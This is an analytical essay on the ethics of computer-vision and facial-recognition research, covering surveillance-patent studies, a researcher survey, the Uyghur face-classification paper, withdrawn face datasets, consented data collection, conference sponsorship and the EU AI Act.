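A paper's failure to discuss its social effects is weak evidence that it serves the powerful, since a proof about optimization might mention neither benefits nor harms and still be useful to anybody. Other findings bear more directly on Kalluri's claim. Of the papers that treated efficiency as a merit, only 15% treated low resource needs as one, while many showed that an efficient method allowed larger models or datasets, which mainly helps organisations that can afford them. The share of papers with an author at a large technology company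 rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19.

These were unusually influential papers, so the percentages do not describe the whole field. The papers also predate NeurIPS's requirement for statements about the broader impact of research, so authors may now write more about harm without having changed what they study.

### From papers to surveillance patents

The study by Kalluri and colleagues traces computer vision research to its applications. It covers more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the most influential in the field, between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

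The team first read 100 papers and 100 patents that cited them. They judged that 90 of the papers and 86 of the patents extracted data about humans. In 71 papers and 65 patents, the data concerned bodies or body parts, such as faces. Most of the others concerned places where people live, work or travel. Only one paper and one patent dealt solely with something other than people.

Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. A system that helps a self-driving car avoid pedestrians can therefore count as surveillance. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, defended this in 404 Media's *How the "Surveillance AI Pipeline" Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, pointing out that such cars record people without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. That is a real concern, but the figure would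 probably be lower if surveillance meant only watching particular people.

The team also searched the 200 documents for technology that gave people full control of the data about them, and found none. Many papers did not discuss data storage. This finding has more to do with power than the 90% figure does, because it concerns who keeps the information.

Some documents obscured the presence of people by calling them "objects". One paper on classifying objects did not mention humans in its text, but tiny print in a figure listed "person sitting" as a category. Kalluri, whose team had talked to patent lawyers, told 404 Media that this usage came from a concerted effort to make it a legal precedent and a convention in the field.

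To cover the full collection, the team wrote a list of 57 words and phrases and searched the patents for them by computer. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% for papers from the 1990s to 79% for those from the 2010s.

The number of papers used in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Much of this increase came from general growth in patenting, since the number of papers cited in any patent rose from 664 to 2,327. If the share of these papers used in surveillance patents had stayed at 50%, their number would still have grown 3.5-fold.

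### How far to trust the word list

All these percentages leave out papers that no patent cites, so they don't measure how much of all computer-vision research leads to surveillance (the 79%) or extracts human data (the 90%). Papers that patents cite are probably more practical than the rest, and practical work may be more likely to involve people.

The word list creates a second problem. Some entries, such as "facial recognition" and "prisoner", are good signs of an interest in people, but others, such as "hand", "office" and "street", are less reliable. A patent might match because it contains the phrase "on the other hand" or describes a robot for cleaning an office.

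The team tested each word on ten random patents that contained it and removed those that proved unreliable. For example, they dropped "store" because it often referred to computer memory. But ten patents is a small test. If a word is misleading in a share p of patents, the chance that ten random patents will all be correct is

(1 − p)¹⁰

which is still 5% when p is about 0.26. Even ten correct results out of ten therefore leave a false-positive rate of up to about 26% possible at 95% confidence. The risk for a whole patent could be higher, because any of the 57 entries can trigger a match.

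Papers cited by more patents also have more chances to be counted. If each patent had a 50% chance of containing a listed word, independently of the others, a paper cited by one patent would have a 50% chance of being counted, and a paper cited by three would have an 87.5% chance. The rise from 50% to 79% could partly reflect a change in the number or length of the citing patents.

Kalluri and colleagues had more than one person read half of the documents in the hand-checked sample, and the readers settled disagreements by discussion. The links between papers and patents were over 99% accurate, although the database missed about 22% of the true links. For a few patents the software could search only the abstract, which would make the count too low. The team also compared the titles of papers, which does not depend on the list. Words such as "shape" and "edge" were typical of the 1990s, and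 "person" and "action" of the 2010s. The field therefore probably did turn towards people, even if the exact percentages are unreliable.

Nature published the study in 2025. Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), a press release in Japanese and English, repeats the 90%, the 86% and the fivefold rise. It does not include the word list, so it does not show whether the list changed after the preprint. The criticisms above apply to the preprint.

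A patent does not show that anyone built the product or used it on people. The study is good evidence that computer-vision research is useful for surveillance, but weaker evidence of how much that research has shifted power. In a statement from Trinity College Dublin, Abeba Birhane, who worked on both studies, suggests that researchers could refuse to work on surveillance projects, protest collectively to have them cancelled, or study the ethics of the field instead.

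### Why another estimate is below 10%

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that less than 10% of computer-vision research was relevant to visual surveillance. Its researchers used software to identify the tasks described in English-language papers from 2015 to 2019. They counted papers on specific tasks such as facial recognition, crowd counting and recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras, but left out some broader search terms, including "video surveillance". The share ranged from about 5% to 8% across regions and years, and in China it was 6% in both 2015 and 2019.

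The two results are compatible because they measure different things. CSET estimated the share of computer-vision papers that addressed surveillance tasks. Kalluri and colleagues started with papers that patents cited and examined what those patents mentioned. CSET found that the most common tasks were general-purpose and could improve many kinds of application. A paper on better object detection would normally fall outside CSET's surveillance count, but Kalluri and colleagues would include it if one patent that cited it contained the word "pedestrian".

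## The survey and the cases in facial-recognition research

In a survey that accompanied its 2020 feature, Nature asked researchers what they consider acceptable. Biometric Update reports that two-thirds of the 480 respondents were from Europe and North America.

### What the researchers said

The largest majority, some 71%, said that biometric research on vulnerable populations is or may be unethical, while about a quarter found it acceptable if the subjects consented. Respondents were more divided about where pictures of faces should come from. Of the 480, 193 (40%) said researchers should get specific informed consent from the people pictured. Nearly 20%, according to ID Tech Wire, thought researchers should be able to use any photo they found online. Others thought it was enough to comply with the image's licence.

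More than 40% of respondents wanted informed consent for research on sensitive traits, such as ethnicity or sexual identity, and about 15% thought nobody should do such research.

Just under half of respondents said that facial-recognition research should need approval from an ethics board, which US universities call an institutional review board (IRB). About a quarter said it depended on the project. Far fewer were confident that the boards could review it adequately. More than half wanted more training in ethics, but only about a quarter of them had received any.

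Respondents worried most about private companies using facial recognition, then government agencies, then the police. They were fairly comfortable with its use for unlocking phones, airport identity checks and police forensics. They were less comfortable with its use in hiring and schools, by companies to track people in public, and by individuals to look up a stranger's name. Over 40% wanted a ban on real-time mass surveillance, and the least popular option was no further regulation.

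### What the numbers can show

If the 480 were a random sample of the field, the margin of error for the 40% who wanted specific consent would be

1.96 × √(0.402 × 0.598 / 480) ≈ 0.044

or about 4 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. The true figure would then probably lie between 36% and 45%.

But people chose whether to reply, and those who care about ethics may have been more likely to. If only 30% of the researchers Nature invited wanted specific consent, but they were one and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.70), or 39%, of the respondents. That error of 9 points would be twice the sampling margin, and a larger survey would not reduce it. The survey could also have underestimated support for specific consent, if the researchers who replied were the ones who felt under attack. A response rate would help readers judge the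 risk, but neither Biometric Update nor ID Tech Wire gives the number invited.

The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers disagree than of the exact percentage holding each view. Whatever the response rate, 193 researchers wanted specific consent and about 90 thought any online photograph was fair to use. In *Beyond face value* (2019), a UK public survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, nearly half of respondents said they should be able to consent to facial recognition or opt out of it. That question was about the technology in general, so the two results are not directly comparable.

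### The paper on Uyghur faces

One of the feature's main examples was research on the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese authorities keep under heavy surveillance in the Xinjiang region. In 2018 a Wiley-owned journal published "Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition", by four academics in China and Wanquan Liu of Curtin University in Australia. They had taken more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University, according to Coda Story, an investigative news site.

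The students were Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean, with 100 from each group. According to *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, a report by the video-surveillance trade publication IPVM, the team compared parts of the face to find which best revealed ethnicity. An area containing the eyes, nose and mouth did best, with an accuracy of 78%, compared with the one-third expected from guessing. The students had posed in ideal lighting, so the method would probably do worse with a street camera.

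The paper attracted little notice until May 2019, when a graduate student, Os Keyes, tweeted about it. That November, Wiley defended it by saying it was about a technology rather than any application, and argued that the field was "enriched by expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". Zou and Schiebinger had also asked for more varied data, but they wanted software that worked equally well for everyone, whereas the paper's software was for telling minorities apart. IPVM notes that the paper's authors found the facial areas that worked best for this purpose unsuitable for general face recognition.

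IPVM also reports that Chinese police widely used software that alerted them when a camera filmed someone who looked Uyghur. This does not show that they used the paper's method. Curtin University's *Four Corners report*, its response to an Australian television programme, describes an allegation that the research "may have been used" by the authorities. But the researchers had such customers in mind. Needham, reporting for Reuters in September 2021, quotes their statement that face recognition had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security".

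Curtin investigated and found in August 2021 that Liu had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethics approval. The authors had sent Wiley a blank consent form that did not tell students the study was about identifying ethnic groups, and a letter of approval dated two months after they submitted the paper. Curtin asked Wiley to retract it. Wiley had issued an expression of concern, a notice warning readers about possible problems, in September 2020. It said it would look at the matter again.

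Wiley's eventual decision is unclear. A library record, *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024), lists a correction to the notice, which suggests the journal was still relying on the notice three years after Curtin's request.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) went further and retracted a separate study that used the same photographs, because its authors had deleted the database and did not say whether they had obtained consent. The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities* (2021) reports that the journal *Human Genetics* also retracted a paper, which used DNA from nearly 38,000 men. Hashemi and Hall, in *Retraction to: J Big Data (2020) 7:2*, withdrew their paper on detecting a "criminal tendency" in faces because they had not sought approval from an ethics committee.

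The reasons in these cases are missing consent or missing approval. A journal that applied only those tests could publish the same research on Uyghur faces if the students had signed adequate consent forms. Most of Nature's respondents seem to have wanted more, since only about a quarter thought consent was enough to make research on vulnerable populations acceptable.

### Faces collected without asking

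In 2019 the artist Adam Harvey and the programmer Jules LaPlace launched MegaPixels, a website that traced where collections of face images came from and who used them. Harvey had charted 29 datasets used in around 900 research projects, according to the passage of Nature's feature that HfG Karlsruhe reproduces.

Harvey (2021) explains the method in *Origins and Endpoints*. For each dataset, the project gathered papers that cited it and checked by hand whether the researchers would have needed to download the images. It left out papers that only mentioned the dataset or used a model somebody else had trained on it. It then recorded the institutions that the papers' authors named. This method shows use in published research, but it would miss a company that downloaded the images and published nothing.

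| Dataset | How its makers got the pictures | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Searching the internet | 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people | Microsoft removed it in 2019 |
| DukeMTMC | Eight cameras on the Duke University campus | Over 2 million video frames of 2,000 students | Its creator removed it in 2019 and apologised |
| UnConstrained College Students | A telephoto lens at an office window in Colorado | Over 1,700 students and staff | Its creators withdrew it |
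| Brainwash | The livestream of a San Francisco café | 11,917 images | Stanford University stopped distributing it |
| MegaFace | Flickr albums | 4.75 million faces, 672,057 identities | The University of Washington stopped distributing it in 2020 |

Harvey found that the Chinese surveillance companies Hikvision and SenseTime and a Chinese military university had published papers using DukeMTMC. More than twice as many citations of the dataset came from China as from the United States, so a survey of mostly Europeans and North Americans reveals little about the people who used it most. In the United States, military and intelligence bodies helped fund the Colorado dataset, and a public records request showed that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman had used MegaFace.

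MegaFace also shows why an image licence is a poor substitute for consent. All its photographs had Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work. The photographer normally holds the copyright and can license a picture of a friend without asking the friend. Most of the licences did not allow commercial use, yet many companies worked with the dataset.

Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields' ethical backslide* summarises a review by Deborah Raji and Genevieve Fried of more than 130 datasets spanning 43 years. Raji and Fried concluded that researchers had largely given up earlier practices, including asking for consent, as their systems needed more data.

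An ethics board's approval did not prevent the problem at Duke. The computer scientist Carlo Tomasi had permission to record people for research on how objects move in video, but the board's guidance ruled out recording outdoors and releasing the data without password protection. He told Nature he had put up posters to alert students. He was the only researcher to apologise. Most of the others said their projects had ended or that researchers had asked for the data to be taken down.

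### Whether withdrawing a dataset stops its use

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), studied 946 papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, a third face dataset or their derivatives, which are new datasets or models made from the originals. The team read about a fifth of the relevant papers for each withdrawn dataset. In that sample, papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. Those counts scale up to about 370 and 270 uses across all the papers the team had listed.

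Some of those researchers had probably started work before the datasets disappeared, so the figures do not prove that withdrawal had no effect. But the pictures were still easy to get. Peng and colleagues found the original MS-Celeb-1M on two file-sharing sites, and five derived datasets containing its images. They found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two of its derivatives were available. One of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of pictures cropped for recognising the same person on different cameras. It became much more popular than the original, which Tomasi's team had made for multi-camera tracking.

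Models trained on a dataset can also remain available after the dataset is withdrawn. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 online code repositories that offered models trained on it had licences permitting commercial use. A company can therefore benefit from the pictures of faces without downloading them, though it is legally unclear whether the original restriction applies to a trained model.

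The withdrawals also left unclear whether researchers should stop using the datasets. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gives a researcher with a saved copy no reason to delete it. Peng and colleagues recommend that creators state plainly when others should stop using a dataset, and that conferences require authors to check for such notices.

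Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used it in December 2022, and compares this with Peng and colleagues' figure of 21. The comparison is weak because the two teams searched differently and the earlier figure counted repositories of trained models. In another case, Kayser-Bril reports in *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* that pictures taken from transgender people's YouTube videos were still online years after their supposed removal.

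### Beyond consent, or too far?

Critics of the field want journals and conferences to consider the purpose of research as well as how scientists obtained the data. According to ID Tech Wire, they want ethics boards that can stop a project before publication, retractions of questionable papers, and an end to links with companies accused of enabling human rights abuses. Chelsea Barabas, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that anyone who designs a facial-recognition algorithm for medicine without considering how the police might use it is "being negligent". Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium who campaigned against the Wiley paper, told IPVM that publishers should block some kinds of research on vulnerable groups in China.

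Anil Jain, a prominent biometrics researcher, warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange". He has a point, because researchers who test commercial face software for bias also need pictures of faces, and a journal that rejected anything the police might find useful would have to reject much computer-vision research. Reviewers would also have to guess how research would later be used. Tomasi's team made its recordings to study motion in video, not for facial recognition, and may not have expected surveillance companies to use them.

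But free exchange also allowed a video of students in North Carolina to reach Hikvision. Peng and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the creators of risky datasets decide on each request for access, so that a university can share data with a team testing for bias and refuse a surveillance company. This would slow some legitimate work, and it would not help with a study like the one on Uyghur faces, where the objection is to the purpose. Refusing to publish is more reasonable there, because the paper listed public security as an application and the police were already buying similar products.

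By 2021 the NeurIPS conference had ethics guidelines that covered the use of datasets, and reviewers for its dataset track could examine new datasets more closely. Such rules give reviewers grounds to object, but they rely on authors to say which data they used. Peng and colleagues could not identify the dataset behind 42 of the 446 citations they tried to trace.

### What consent costs

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, Nature, November 2025) describes a face and body dataset collected by a team at Sony AI. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. All the participants signed consent forms explaining how others would use the pictures, and they can withdraw at any time without losing their pay. Half of them earned at least 12 times the local minimum wage for the time involved. The team used software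 to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, then checked each picture by hand.

The dataset is for testing software for bias. For example, three programs that check whether two pictures show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she", and the team traced the gap to these people's more varied hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the software handle varied hairstyles better, without collecting more pictures of women's faces.

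Training a system this way is harder. Xiang and colleagues paid almost $308,500 for 28,703 images and rejected nearly two-thirds of them, so each image they kept cost about $30. At that rate, a dataset as large as MS-Celeb-1M would cost about $300 million. These figures exclude staff time and the roughly $450,000 that Sony AI spent on checking, legal services and a data platform. The team accepts that nobody yet has an ethical method that works at the scale training requires.

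Paying people also gave some of them a reason to cheat. The team removed 3,848 images because it suspected that the sender was not the person in the picture. It then searched online for pictures of 400 randomly chosen people from those who remained, and found 14 of them. A match does not prove fraud, since people can submit photographs they have already posted. Still, even this dataset may include a few faces of people who never agreed to be in it.

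### Who sponsors the conferences

The critics' demand that conferences avoid certain sponsors would affect many companies. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched each sponsor's website, then news reports and six databases of military and surveillance suppliers. They found military ties for 136 sponsors (29%) and surveillance ties for another 70 (15%), or 44% in total. About 30% of these 206 sponsors did not advertise their ties.

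The 44% figure gives Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons, the same weight as a general technology company with one documented defence application. The study does not measure how much each sponsor gave or whether the funding influenced the research. Like the surveillance-patent study, it is evidence of who finds the field useful.

One of its examples connects the arguments about fairness and power. In 2020 a workshop at the European Conference on Computer Vision held a contest, with 151 participants, to reduce gender and skin-colour bias in face verification. AnyVision, an Israeli facial-recognition company, paid for the €2,000 in prizes and helped to label the images. Garcia and Katirai report that the company's main clients included Israeli authorities and that its systems were in use across the occupied Palestinian territories. More accurate software could spare a Palestinian from being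 mistaken for a suspect, but would also make everyone else at a checkpoint easier to track.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act now bans AI systems that build or expand facial-recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or security cameras, according to the summary *Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. Scraping was already legally risky under the EU's older privacy law. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that several European regulators imposed large fines on the face-search company Clearview AI between 2022 and 2024.

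The Act also bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places, with three exceptions. SAIG, a guide to the Act, lists these as searching for missing people and victims of serious crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or another specific threat to life, and finding suspects in crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage after a crime. Many of Nature's respondents likewise wanted to ban live mass surveillance but were fairly comfortable with police forensics.

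Software that infers people's race from their faces is also illegal in the EU, with an exception for law enforcement. A shop could not use a European version of the Uyghur alarm, but a police force might be able to, depending on how the exception applied. The Act does not cover military uses. Garcia and Katirai point out that this leaves armies free to use emotion recognition, which employers in the EU may not use on their staff except for medical or safety reasons.
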